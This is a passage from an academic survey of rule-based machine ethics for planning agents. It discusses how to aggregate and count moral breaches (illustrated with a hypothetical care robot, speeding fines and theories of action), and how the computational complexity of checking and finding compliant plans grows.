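Suppose the robot in plan B returns the card before the nurse misses it. Without a permanent record of the taking, the final state contains nothing bad, so the taking affects neither the utilitarian nor the do-no-harm verdict. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their do-no-harm principle allows harm that the agent later heals. They leave the modeller to carry important facts from intermediate states into the final one, and suggest using special harm facts that stay true permanently. Krarup and colleagues' planner marks each harm that an action produces but clears the mark when a later action removes the harm, so it also misses harm that is later undone.

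Repair also affects the search for a plan. Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan that is impermissible halfway through may become permissible later, whereas an early breach always counts against a plan when costs are added up. Benninger's planner therefore cannot discard an impermissible partial plan, but gives it a lower priority the more avoidable harms it contains.

Whether a later repair should erase a wrong depends on the wrong, and Weld and Etzioni let the designer decide this for each condition. Under "dont-disturb", no action may make the condition false at any point. Under "restore", the condition only has to hold again at the end. For example, a program may unpack compressed files if it compresses them again afterwards, but it may not delete a file that has no backup. A "dont-disturb" condition takes priority over the user's orders, but a "restore" condition does not. Both take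 the starting state as their reference, so the program does not have to fix violations that already existed.

If the whole cost of 5 is permanent, returning the card does not improve the robot's moral score. The designer could instead split the cost into a permanent −3 for taking the card and a further −2 that applies only while the nurse is without it. Returning the card would then improve plan B from −5 to −3. Ordinary action costs are never negative, so the act of returning the card cannot subtract 2 from the total. An additive planner would have to add the 2 at the end if the robot still had the card.

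Permanent records make the do-no-harm principle forbid any plan with a breach, because leaving out all the robot's actions would remove every record. If the records are the only bad facts in the model, the principle forbids only those plans, which makes it equivalent to a veto on any breach.

### Excused wrongs and explanations

Critics object that judging a plan by its final state can excuse wrongs committed along the way. In the footbridge case, the final state is worth 8 points more if the bystander pushes the man. The designer could subtract a penalty for the push itself, but pushing would score lower than not pushing only if that penalty exceeded 8, and Lindner and colleagues' figure is only 1.

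The objection applies to the utilitarian principle but not to every form of whole-plan evaluation. Double effect forbids the push however good the final state is. A modeller can also add records of wrongs, as described above, but in practice might forget to. An additive system automatically counts every breach of its rules against the plan, while a final-state system counts a repaired breach only if its modeller has provided a record.

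Whole-plan verdicts can also be harder to explain than a veto, which the program can explain by citing one bad action. To explain a refusal under the do-no-harm principle, the program must identify a harm and a set of actions whose omission would have prevented it. In the refrigerator example, this means citing the open door and the unplugged refrigerator together. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) discusses such cases, where more than one cause would have been enough, as a problem for extracting reasons automatically. Permission is harder to justify than refusal, because the program has to show that there is no set of actions whose omission would have prevented the harm.

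Krarup and colleagues' user study is mildly encouraging. Readers of the do-no-harm explanation, like readers of the deontological one, thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing the man than readers of the utilitarian one did. The do-no-harm readers had therefore applied a principle about results to a new case. However, the study used only single-action plans, so it did not test reasoning about combinations. Krarup and colleagues also suggest that a principle with several parts, such as double effect, may need explaining before people can follow a verdict based on it.

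A numerical total does not guarantee a good explanation either. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that agents trained through human feedback can offer no real justification for a decision beyond having maximised the reward. A program with explicit conditions can report more. Under double effect, it can give two separate reasons for refusing to push the man: pushing is bad in itself, and his death would be the means of saving the others.

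## What counts as one breach

Most of these methods depend on how many breaches a plan contains, or at least on where one action ends and the next begins. In the care robot example these are given, with three deceptions in plan A and one taking in plan B. Real conduct is often harder to divide. A robot might tell one porter three lies in a single conversation, deceive three people with one announcement, or drive too fast for an hour. The designer has to decide how many breaches each of these contains before a total such as 6 has any meaning.

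### The speeding puzzle

Torrengo and Varzi (2006), in *Crimes and Punishments*, describe John, who drives at 150 km/h where the limit is 130. Speed cameras at kilometres 50 and 100 catch him, and he gets two fines. A third camera between them would have led to a third fine. If every measurement reveals a separate offence, John could in principle owe uncountably many fines for speeding along a single metre of road.

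People can count killings, but speeding comes in amounts and has no natural unit. To find out which prohibitions have this problem, Torrengo and Varzi use a standard philosophical classification of actions and consider how to count breaches of a ban on each type.

| Type | Example | Number of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement: happens in an instant | reaching the top of a mountain | the number of instants at which it happens |
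| Accomplishment: takes time and has a built-in end | climbing the mountain | the number of complete performances |
| Activity: takes time and has no built-in end | walking uphill | no obvious answer |
| State: a lasting condition | knowing the way up | none, because a ban on a state is really a ban on some related action |

A ban on being asleep in class is really a ban on falling asleep there and staying asleep. Achievements are easy to count, but banning one makes sense only if the achievement completes an earlier activity. A sign can forbid people to cross a line, but forbidding them to find money on the floor would be odd.

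Counting only complete performances is too lenient. If John is forbidden to cross a street, and he walks most of the way across before turning back, he has surely broken the rule even though he never crossed. Adam and Eve could likewise eat from the forbidden tree all day and claim that they never ate a whole apple, because they left the cores. A lie that nobody believes is not a completed deception, so a robot that counted only completed deceptions could lie freely to anyone who would not believe it. Torrengo and Varzi conclude that such bans usually cover the underlying activity as well, so counting breaches still requires counting activities.

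They consider two criteria for activities and reject both. The first counts a breach at every moment the agent is engaged in the activity. Any part of an hour's speeding is itself speeding, so this gives infinitely many breaches, or at best an enormous number.

The second criterion counts each unbroken stretch of speeding as one breach. Suppose John speeds for almost the whole of an hour's drive, while Tom covers the same 150 kilometres but speeds only for a minute near kilometre 50 and again near kilometre 100. Tom then commits two breaches to John's one, although he speeds for far less time. A car that minimised this count would have a reason to keep speeding if slowing down meant having to speed again later. Counting a breach each time a driver stops speeding is no better, because a police officer who pulled him over would be making him commit the offence.

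Torrengo and Varzi end with a third criterion. The number of breaches is the largest number of non-overlapping stretches of a fixed length during which the agent is engaged in the activity, and the context determines that length. With a length of one minute, John has about 60 breaches and Tom has 2. For a ban on building houses, the unit would be an amount of building rather than a length of time. They accept that the choice of unit is conventional. A community can have good reasons for its unit, but no further fact makes that unit the correct one.

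The criterion also needs a rule for breaches shorter than its unit of time. If the unit is ten minutes, neither of Tom's bursts of speeding lasts that long, so he commits no breaches, and a driver could speed for nine minutes at a time without committing one. Rounding each burst up to one unit gives Tom 2 breaches and John 6, although John sped for thirty times as long. A shorter unit reduces this distortion.

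### Splitting and merging steps

A designer faces the same problem when choosing the length of a planner's time steps. Suppose every step that includes speeding costs 1. An hour of speeding then costs 60 with one-minute steps and 6 with ten-minute steps. If the only alternative is a plan with a single breach that costs 20, a planner that minimises the sum chooses the alternative in the first case and speeding in the second. The maximum cost of a speeding step is 1 in both cases. A planner that could choose between one-minute and ten-minute actions would reduce the sum by 9 by replacing ten short speeding actions with one long one, although the car would do the same thing.

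If the plans break only the speed limit, the unit hardly matters, because changing it multiplies every total by roughly the same factor. It matters when speeding has to be weighed against something else, because the step length then in effect sets how much speeding counts. Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning robot waited three steps for a puddle to evaporate, at a cost of about 3, to avoid damage that would have cost 200. If they had divided each step into a hundred shorter ones and kept the same cost per step, waiting would have cost 300 without discounting, so the robot would have vacuumed up the puddle and damaged itself.

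The sum stays the same under any division if costs are proportional to something measurable that adds up across the parts of an action. Let m(a) be the amount of this quantity in action a, and let c(a) = k × m(a), with the same k for every action. If a consists of two parts, a′ and a″, and m(a) = m(a′) + m(a″), then

c(a′) + c(a″) = k × [m(a′) + m(a″)] = k × m(a) = c(a).

Time meets this condition, and so does harm if the designer can measure it. At a cost of 1 per minute, an hour costs 60 whether the plan uses one-minute or ten-minute steps. But the maximum cost of a step is 1 with one-minute steps and 10 with ten-minute steps, so setting the cost per minute stabilises the sum but makes the maximum depend on how the plan divides the hour.

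Taking the maximum works only if the cost of a step measures something that does not build up over time, such as speed. Suppose the cost is the car's highest speed over the limit during that step. If John drives 20 km/h over the limit for an hour, the maximum is 20 however the designer divides the hour into steps. The sum would be 1,200 with one-minute steps and 120 with ten-minute steps.

Merging actions can also change the verdict on the care robot's plans. If the designer treats plan A's three deceptions as one action, "get through the building by deception", with a cost of 6, the sum is still 6, but the maximum rises from 2 to 6. That is above plan B's 5, so plan B now ranks higher under worst-case aggregation. A veto with a limit of 3 now rules out plan A, the only plan it had permitted.

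With a measured cost, the designer can compare John and Tom without counting breaches. Excess speed multiplied by time gives 20 kilometres for John (20 km/h for an hour) and about 0.67 for Tom (20 km/h for two minutes). A designer who thinks danger rises faster than speed can square the excess first, and the total will still not depend on how the plan is divided into steps. A measured cost suits addition better than rank-first comparison, because two plans rarely tie on a graded score.

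Plan A contains no taking, so its count of takings is zero however the designer divides the plan into units. A program that ranks any taking as worse than any amount of deception therefore chooses plan A over plan B, whether it counts one deception or three hundred. A veto on any breach also gives the same result whatever the unit, provided that the unit is not so long that short breaches go uncounted.

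Another way to reduce the effect of step length is to use the share of steps in breach. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* scores a car's compliance with each rule as the percentage of all time steps at which the car does not break it, then combines the scores in a weighted mean. Halving the length of the steps leaves the percentages roughly unchanged. However, steps at which a rule does not apply count as compliant, so a car scores high on any rule that rarely applies. If a rule applies at 2 per cent of the steps and the car breaks it every time, the car still scores 98 per cent. This problem matters less in the paper, which uses the scores only to compare two control methods.

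### One action or two

A brief action can also be hard to count. Brutus stabbed Caesar and thereby killed him. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson hold that the stabbing and the killing are one action under two descriptions, while Alvin Goldman and Jaegwon Kim argue that they are two actions.

In *Action and Crime*, Goldman describes Ned playing the piano, which puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. Ned's playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. If his playing and his putting Dolly to sleep were the same action, whatever was true of one would be true of the other. Goldman concludes that they are different actions, although Ned puts Dolly to sleep by playing the piano. Goldman arranges such actions in a tree, with a bodily movement at the root and everything the person does by making that movement on the branches.

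The legal philosopher Michael Moore objects that this view produces too many actions. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, he has surely kissed her only once. Goldman replies that there is only one action of the type "kissing". The tender kissing and the kissing on the cheek belong to other types, so they don't add to the number of kissings.

The dispute over how to count actions often makes no difference to a rule-based program. Goldman imagines a person who drives drunk, on the wrong side of the road and too fast. Goldman counts three offences, whereas on the view he opposes there is only one action. But a program that checks one action against three rules also finds three breaches, so it gets the same count without relying on Goldman's theory.

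The two views differ more when one action breaks the same rule several times. In one of Moore's cases, Smith kills both Jones and Long with a single shot. If there is one action and one rule against killing, there seems to be only one breach, although killing two people is clearly worse than killing one. Goldman can count two killings. Moore counts a single action but distinguishes wrongs by their victims, so killing Jones and killing Long are different types of wrong.

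Suppose the care robot clears its way by falsely announcing over a loudspeaker that a corridor is closed, and three people believe it. If this counts as one deception, the plan has a moral cost of 2 and is better than plan B. If it counts as three, the cost is 6 and plan B is better. Moore's method also gives 6, so a designer who thinks each victim should count does not have to decide which theory of action is right.

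Goldman's view can also produce too many offences. A single punch may be both battery and aggravated battery, and the law should not punish the attacker for both. Goldman suggests that nobody should be punished for both a greater offence and a lesser one it includes if both come from the same bodily movement. He notes that a Pennsylvania court limited multiple punishments for a single "act, transaction, or episode", and suspects the court listed three terms because "act" alone was ambiguous.

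A system need not penalize each breach separately. Torrengo and Varzi point out that someone who thinks Brutus committed two crimes can still hold that he deserves only one punishment, because he committed one crime by committing the other. Similarly, a designer can have the system record two breaches but apply only one penalty.

In *Action Individuation*, Maher proposes that actions differ in their normative roles, meaning what licenses them and what they license. If he is right, a designer cannot divide a plan into actions before bringing in norms, because the division depends on those norms.

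### Overlapping rules

Suppose a designer gives the care robot two rules, "do not lie" and "do not deceive", with a moral cost of 2 each. A lie that somebody believes breaks both rules and costs 4, while a true but misleading statement costs only 2. The robot therefore has a reason to mislead people with true statements, which the designer may not have intended. The overlap can also reverse the ranking of two plans. If plan A required only two deceptions, both of them lies, it would cost 4 under the original rules and beat plan B, but it would cost 8 under the overlapping rules and lose. Neufeld's violation counting has the same weakness, because it adds one for every unmet obligation.

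Splitting a rule can have a similar effect. Suppose the designer replaces the rule about property with two more detailed ones, "do not take another person's property without permission" and "do not take another person's key card without permission", and assigns a cost of 5 to each. Plan B now costs 10 instead of 5, so plan A has the lower cost at 6, even though the actions in plan B haven't changed. Assigning 2.5 to each rule instead keeps plan B at 5, but then taking any property other than a key card without permission costs only 2.5.

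Overlaps can also arise through logic. In standard deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about obligations, an obligation to do one thing entails an obligation to do anything that follows from it. If John must pay £100 in cash, he must also pay £100. Robaldo and Liga (2025), in *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, ask what the penalty would be for breaking the more general obligation. They assume that every obligation has a penalty, even if a judge must decide it later. They find no suitable penalty for this one, so they reject the inference.

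When two equivalent obligations are violated, Robaldo and Liga's program marks both as violated but applies the penalty only once. In their example, John owes his landlord £100 in rent, and the landlord would also accept €118. Paying either amount fulfils both the obligation to pay £100 and the obligation to pay €118, and paying neither violates both. The penalty is a new obligation to leave the apartment.

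Robaldo and Liga also discuss definitions such as "bicycles count as vehicles". Under one existing logic, someone obliged to buy a bicycle is also obliged to buy a vehicle. They would use the definition only to check compliance, not to create duties, so someone obliged to buy a vehicle could fulfil the obligation by buying a bicycle.

This approach would stop a program from adding a second penalty for the care robot. If every lie were a deception, a ban on deception would entail a ban on lying, but the inferred ban would carry no penalty. The robot would still be penalized twice for a lie if a designer had written both bans and given each its own penalty. The approach also requires specifying which obligations are equivalent.

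When a designer has written overlapping rules, one remedy is to count only the most specific rule that an action breaks. This works well when one rule is a special case of another, as with the rules about the key card and about property in general. The specific rule should usually have at least as high a moral cost as the general one, because otherwise an action that breaks both rules would have a lower cost than one that breaks only the general rule. Rules against lying and deceiving are harder to handle because neither is a special case of the other, since some lies deceive nobody and some deceptions involve no lie.

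Other actions break two rules for different reasons. Suppose the robot gets the nurse's card by falsely telling her that it needs checking, and then keeps it. The robot has both deceived her and taken her property, and neither rule is a special case of the other, so a moral cost of 7 seems right. The designer therefore has to check whether each pair of overlapping rules forbids an action for the same reason, and this work grows quickly with the number of rules.

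### Violations by automated vehicles

Researchers who write traffic rules for automated vehicles have to decide whether a violation incurs one penalty or keeps adding penalties. *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, a 2020 paper, turns each rule into an automaton that tracks the drive and registers violations. In an earlier design, the automaton could never return to a compliant state after a violation. The 2020 version resets it after each violation, so a car that overtakes on the right three times receives three penalties. When a rule requires the car to do something eventually, a car that has not done it by the end receives one penalty. Resetting the automaton does not solve the speeding puzzle, because if the rule is that the car must always stay below the limit, every time step above the limit triggers another reset and another penalty.

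*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) scores violations at three levels: at a single moment, over the whole drive for each road user or object involved, and over all of them together. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* uses the same levels. A designer can combine the scores differently at each level, for example by taking the worst moment for each cyclist and then adding across cyclists. Under that method, a car that passes one cyclist too closely for ten seconds and another for one second would have two violations, each graded by its closest approach. The length of the time steps would make little difference to the total.

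A recorded violation may also have an excuse. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, simulate vehicles at road junctions under part of the UK Highway Code and distinguish three types of violation. A monitor, which stands in for a camera or the police, records a *potential* violation when a vehicle fails to stop at a red light. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to proceed. An ordinary car was not allowed to, so its violation is *punishable*, while the violation by an ambulance that did not have to give way to anyone is *mitigated* and carries no penalty.

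This arrangement separates what a camera records from what the vehicle is penalized for. John's fines depended on the number of cameras, but a validator could merge several records of the same conduct before a penalty is set. The designer must still decide how mitigated violations count toward a moral total. Sartor and colleagues' ambulance receives no penalty, however many red lights it passes. Someone who thinks that a justified violation is still regrettable could assign it a small penalty instead, which would make the ambulance more likely to choose a route with fewer red lights.

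### Choosing a unit

Italy now has a legal answer to John's problem. Under *Legge 25 novembre 2024, n. 177* (2024), a road safety law published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, a driver can pay a combined fine for several speeding violations if automatic devices recorded them within one hour, for the same vehicle and on roads under the same authority. The driver pays the fine for the gravest violation, increased by a third, if this is less than the total of the separate fines.

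At 150 km/h, John took 20 minutes to drive from one camera to the other, so he would qualify if one authority ran the whole road. The minimum fine for his speed is €173, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Highway Code*, an interview with a police commissioner. He would pay about €231 instead of two fines totalling €346, and being caught by a third camera within the hour would not increase the amount.

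The Italian code uses other units for other violations. When remote devices catch a driver repeatedly entering the same restricted traffic zone, the driver receives one fine per calendar day. A police circular, the Dipartimento della Pubblica Sicurezza's *Prime disposizioni operative*, explains that drivers who park illegally for more than 24 hours pay again for each 24-hour period. These differences fit Torrengo and Varzi's view that the unit is a convention.

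The one-hour formula, applied to all the breaches in a delivery, would give the care robot's plans moral costs of about 2.67 for A, 5 for B and 6.67 for C. Plan A ranks first, as it does under worst-case aggregation, but the formula also separates B from C. Its weakness is that three hundred deceptions in one delivery carry no more moral cost than two. A robot that expected to deceive several people would therefore do better under the formula by deceiving them all on the same trip.

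The table shows the number of breaches in three cases under three ways of counting. An episode is one delivery or one drive, and any part of a minute counts as a whole minute.

| Unit | One short announcement deceives three people | Three short lies deceive one porter, minutes apart | An hour of speeding on an empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minute | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| Person wronged | 3 | 1 | 0 |

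Counting each episode as one breach is simple and prevents a small fault from producing a huge total, but it gives the robot no reason to stop once it has broken the rule. Counting each minute as a breach suits speeding, because the danger continues for as long as the car is too fast. This method works poorly for deception, because a lie told quickly can do as much damage as one told slowly.

Counting one breach per person reflects each person's separate complaint, but it leaves out the second and third lies to the porter and any speeding on an empty road. The program also has to record whom it has already wronged. Counting one breach for each pair of a lie and a person it deceives gives 3 in both deception cases and needs no such record.

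Penalizing the robot only under the most specific rule determines which rule applies, but not how many times the robot has broken it. A designer would have to combine this approach with one of these units for counting breaches.

No single unit works well in all three cases, so the designer should choose one for each rule when setting its cost. If deception costs 2 per delivery, plan A costs 2 and is preferred to plan B. If it costs 2 per person, plan A costs 6 and plan B is preferred. When the rule set gives the number 2 without a unit, the programmer who divides the plan into steps chooses the unit, perhaps without noticing.

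## How the work grows with the number of rules

Once a designer has decided what counts as a breach, a computer can usually count breaches quickly. Testing 20 simple rules at each step of a 50-step plan takes only 1,000 tests. Other parts of the work can grow much faster. The work divides into four tasks: listing the rules, checking a given plan against them, finding the best plan, and verifying that the system behaves correctly in every case.

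### Listing the rules

The most direct way to write down a rule set is a table listing a verdict for every action in every situation. If ten yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, and with five possible actions the table needs 5,120 entries. Each additional feature doubles the number of entries. With 30 features and the same five actions, the table needs about 5.4 billion entries, too many to fill in by hand. A single general rule such as "do not deceive anyone" covers a large part of the table.

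General rules can conflict, however, so the designer has to compare them. Twenty rules form 190 pairs. The designer also has to check larger groups, because three rules can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose a robot must take medicine upstairs, must not use the lift and must not use the stairs, and there is no other way up. It can obey any two of these rules but not all three. Twenty rules have 1,048,576 subsets, and any subset of two or more rules could contain a conflict.

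There are also about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to rank 20 rules strictly from most to least grave, but the designer doesn't have to consider them all. She can insert the rules one at a time into a sorted list, comparing each new rule with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. For 20 rules this takes at most 69 comparisons. The method works only if her judgements are consistent. If she thinks lying is worse than stealing, stealing worse than trespassing, and trespassing worse than lying, no ranking can match her judgements.

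### Fast answers from stored knowledge

Stenseke (2023) argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that rule-based ethics needs as little computation as many researchers think only after someone has gathered and stored the necessary knowledge. A machine that has stored the right action for every possible input can respond in constant time, that is, equally fast however many inputs it has stored. But it needs enough memory for all the entries, it must recognise each situation correctly, and the stored action must be appropriate every time that situation occurs. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" translates fairly easily into avoiding collisions, but a social robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways, many of which it might not recognise.

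Stenseke also analyses the golden rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you". A machine choosing between two actions has to make 80 billion comparisons if it consults five preferences for each of the world's 8 billion people. A fast computer can manage that, but finding out what all those people prefer is a much bigger problem.

Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, measured how much work stored rules can save. They simulated ten situations in which each possible action had a random value between −40 and 40. The agent learned an action's value only by trying it. They ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each:

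- An exhaustive algorithm tried every action, and from then on compared all the recorded values before each choice.
- A less demanding algorithm took the first action that it knew to have a positive value.
- A hybrid algorithm searched exhaustively, then stored the best action as a rule for that situation.

The hybrid reached the same values as the exhaustive algorithm in a twentieth of the program steps. The less demanding algorithm was also faster than the exhaustive one, but it chose worse actions. To discover its rules, though, the hybrid had to perform every action once, including the worst. A care robot should not have to take a nurse's key card to learn that taking it is wrong, and Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this kind of exploration only where no action has devastating consequences.

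Neufeld saves work in a similar way but derives the answers from written rules, so the agent doesn't have to try anything harmful first. One run of the theorem prover that counts violations is fast, because its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rules and facts. But training may need thousands or millions of runs, many of them repeats. Neufeld's program therefore computes the violation counts once, before training starts, and stores them in a table called the normative filter.

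Each state in the Travelling Merchant game has 38 yes-or-no labels, such as whether there is a rock to the north or whether the merchant has ore. These labels have about 275 billion combinations, so Neufeld builds the filter from only the labels that the rules mention. The pacifist rules mention two, being in a dangerous area and being under attack, which leaves four combinations for each action. The program built this filter in 484 milliseconds.

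| Training episodes | Time with the theorem prover | Time with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 ms | 3.34 ms |
| 1,500 | 2,258.94 ms | 10.40 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 ms | 20.85 ms |

The filter reduced training time by about 99.5 per cent, and at these rates the time saved matched the time spent building it after roughly 330 episodes. But the pacifist rule set is tiny, and each further label in the rules doubles the size of the filter. With 20 rules that each mentioned one new label, the filter would need 1,048,576 combinations for each action. Neufeld suggests leaving out combinations that never occur, which would help if the designer could identify them.

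### Checking a finished plan

The work grows much faster when a verdict depends on combinations of actions. Stenseke explains why with the example of a salad bar. A customer who rates each ingredient separately and takes the ones she likes needs 1,000 ratings for 1,000 ingredients. However, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good but be horrible together, so she must consider every combination to be sure of finding the best salad. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take her about 34 years at one salad per second. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years.

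Actions also have an order. Four actions form 15 sets, but 64 sequences if no action occurs twice. Ten actions form 9,864,100 such sequences.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows in the worst case. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input multiplies n² by four, whereas adding a single item doubles 2ⁿ. Three classes of harder problems matter here:

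- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find.
- **co-NP** contains those in which every "no" has such a proof.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a problem that is complete for any of these three classes, but nobody has proved it.

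Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is to check a given plan under each of their principles.

| Principle | Difficulty | What would show that a plan is impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological veto | polynomial time | one bad action |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | a harm, and a set of actions whose omission would have prevented it |
| No harm as a means | co-NP-complete | a harm, and a set of its occurrences without which the plan would miss its goal |
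| Double effect | co-NP-complete | failure of any one of its five conditions |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | a harm, and another plan that avoids it |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | another plan that reaches a better state |

The deontological veto needs one pass through the plan, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the plan's length, provided the designer has already supplied the value of each action. Stenseke and Balkenius point out that an earlier analysis by Reynolds reached a conflicting result. Reynolds found that both rule-based and outcome-based ethics take exponential time in the worst case. Stenseke and Balkenius conclude that researchers still understand the subject poorly.

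For do-no-harm, Lindner and colleagues show how to turn a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a plan. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause offers three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the solver must choose values for the variables that meet at least one condition in every clause. The corresponding plan works like this:

1. At the start, a harm is present and every variable is false.
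2. The robot performs one action for each variable, which makes that variable true.
3. It performs one action for each clause, which records whether the clause holds.
4. Another action removes the harm if all the clauses hold.
5. The last action brings the harm back.

Leaving out a variable's action keeps that variable false, so choosing which of these actions to omit sets the puzzle's values. The robot could have avoided the harm only by leaving out the last action and choosing values that satisfy every clause. A program that could always check do-no-harm quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Thirty variables already give more than a billion choices.

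The proof for the utilitarian principle starts from an arbitrary planning problem. Lindner and colleagues add two facts, here called "bonus" and "solved". Each is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. The robot can make "bonus" true at any time, but it can make "solved" true only after reaching the original goal. A plan whose single action makes "bonus" true ends in a state worth 1. That plan is permissible unless the robot could reach a state worth 2, which is possible only if the original problem has a solution. Checking a one-step plan can therefore be as hard as solving any planning problem. With 20 yes-or-no facts, a planning problem has 1,048,576 possible states, and its shortest solution may have to pass through nearly all of them.

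Better programming can make the do-no-harm check faster, but the number of shortened versions of a plan still doubles with each added action. Benninger records the states that all these versions would reach. When the plan gains an action, the program extends each recorded state twice, once with the action and once without it, instead of running every shortened plan again from the start. Benninger also describes a way to guide the search with less computation, by counting the harms in a state without checking whether the plan caused them. The program then applies the full test only to plans that reach the goal, and stops at the first avoidable harm.

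### How soon each method can stop

The methods that work from breaches by single actions all use the same tests, but some can skip part of them. With 20 rules and a plan of 50 steps, as before, there are 1,000 tests in all. A program that vetoes any breach can stop at the first one it finds. If the plan breaks a rule at its third step, the program needs at most 60 tests to reject it. Approving a plan takes all 1,000, because a breach could occur at the last step. A veto with a higher limit can also skip rules whose breaches fall below that limit. With a limit of 3, the care robot never has to test for deception, which has a moral cost of only 2.

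A ranking lets the program test the gravest rules first. If three of the 20 rules are in the top rank, comparing two plans on that rank takes 300 tests instead of the 2,000 needed to test both plans fully. The program can stop there if one plan has more top-rank breaches than the other. But most plans contain no grave breach, so the counts are often equal and the program must also test the lower-ranked rules.

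To compute an exact sum, the program must check every applicable rule at every step, because any rule it skips might have added to the total. Finding the plan with the lowest total takes less work, because moral costs are never negative. Once the program knows that plan B's total is 5, it can abandon plan A at the third deception, when the running total reaches 6, along with every longer plan that begins the same way. Worst-case aggregation allows a similar shortcut. If the program has already found plan A, with a maximum of 2, it can abandon plans B and C as soon as the robot takes the card.

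None of these methods needs more tests than the number of rules times the number of steps, so checking speed is a weak reason to prefer a veto to a sum. It is a much stronger reason to prefer either of them to do-no-harm, where the work can double with each action in the plan.

### Finding and counting plans

Finding a plan can be hard even without moral rules. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) places the question of whether a plan exists in PSPACE, but warns that worst-case results may have very little bearing on the problems typical of a given field. The question becomes easier if the plan's length is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, because a program can then check any proposed plan quickly. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) states that finding such a plan is NP-complete.

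Moral rules can make the search easier or harder. A veto removes actions, leaving fewer plans to consider. With a sum, the planner can keep just the best total for each state, and with a ranking, just the best list of counts. If the designer has not said how to trade one rule against another, the planner must keep every undominated option. Kolker and colleagues explain that an option is undominated when no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Plan C is dominated because plan B involves the same taking and one fewer deception, but the planner must keep both A and B.

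The number of undominated options can grow quickly with the number of rules. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and can break each rule at most once per step, so each rule's violation count is between 0 and 20. With two rules, the planner has to keep at most 21 lists for each state, one for each possible count under the first rule. With ten rules, the limit is 21⁹, or about 790 billion. Choosing an aggregation method before the search avoids this growth.

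A designer might also want to know how many compliant plans there are, to see how much freedom the rules leave. Counting has to account for every plan, while a search for one plan can stop as soon as it finds one. Counting is easy if the steps are independent, because the program can multiply the number of allowed actions at each step. Two allowed actions at each of 20 steps give 1,048,576 plans. This doesn't work when an early choice affects which later actions the rules allow.

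Speck and colleagues report that counting plans of polynomially limited length is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. Counting plans is at least as hard as finding one, because anyone who knows how many plans exist also knows whether any do, and computer scientists consider it harder. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) reports that without the length limit, deciding whether at least k plans exist is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether one exists, although dealing with many plans is much harder in practice.

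Speck and colleagues built a tool called Planalyst that counts plans without listing them. It translates the planning problem into a logical formula with exactly one solution for each plan, then rewrites the formula in a form that makes counting fast. It works well even with trillions of plans.

The designer often needs less than a full count. Deciding whether some plan contains a given action is NP-complete, and deciding whether every plan contains it is co-NP-complete. Neither taking nor deceiving occurs in all three of the care robot's plans, so the robot can avoid either one, but not both.

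### Planning with a limited budget

A robot with a deadline may have to act before it has considered everything. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe the resulting choice between breadth and depth. Breadth, b, is the number of people or groups that the machine represents separately, plus the number of links between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps it looks ahead. In their simplified model,

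cost = αb + βbHᵖ, where α and β are positive and p is at least 1.

If the budget is fixed and large compared with αb, the maximum depth is roughly proportional to 1/b^(1/p). Doubling the breadth halves the depth when p = 1 and reduces it by about 29 per cent when p = 2. The model leaves out the work of searching through alternative plans, which in the worst case grows exponentially with depth.

They illustrate the danger of shallow planning with a small invented social network of two extremists, two moderates and one "connector". A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. Higher scores are better:

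| Steps considered | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, which is the worse choice in the long run. Too little breadth leads to the same mistake, because a planner that treats the extremists and the connector as one group cannot sanction only the extremists.

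Rules save work in this framework because the planner can ignore forbidden plans. But the same rule may have to hold for every person at every step, so 20 rules, 100 people and 50 steps would require 100,000 tests. Each added person or step can also rule out more plans, until none is left. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that strict rules work best with moderate breadth and depth. They associate addition with large groups whose members affect each other only weakly. They think worst-case evaluation suits small groups with serious objections to consider, although they apply it to the worst-off person, not the worst action. They describe their versions of the ethical theories as caricatures, so these conclusions are hypotheses about where each method is efficient, not measurements.

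### Verifying every case

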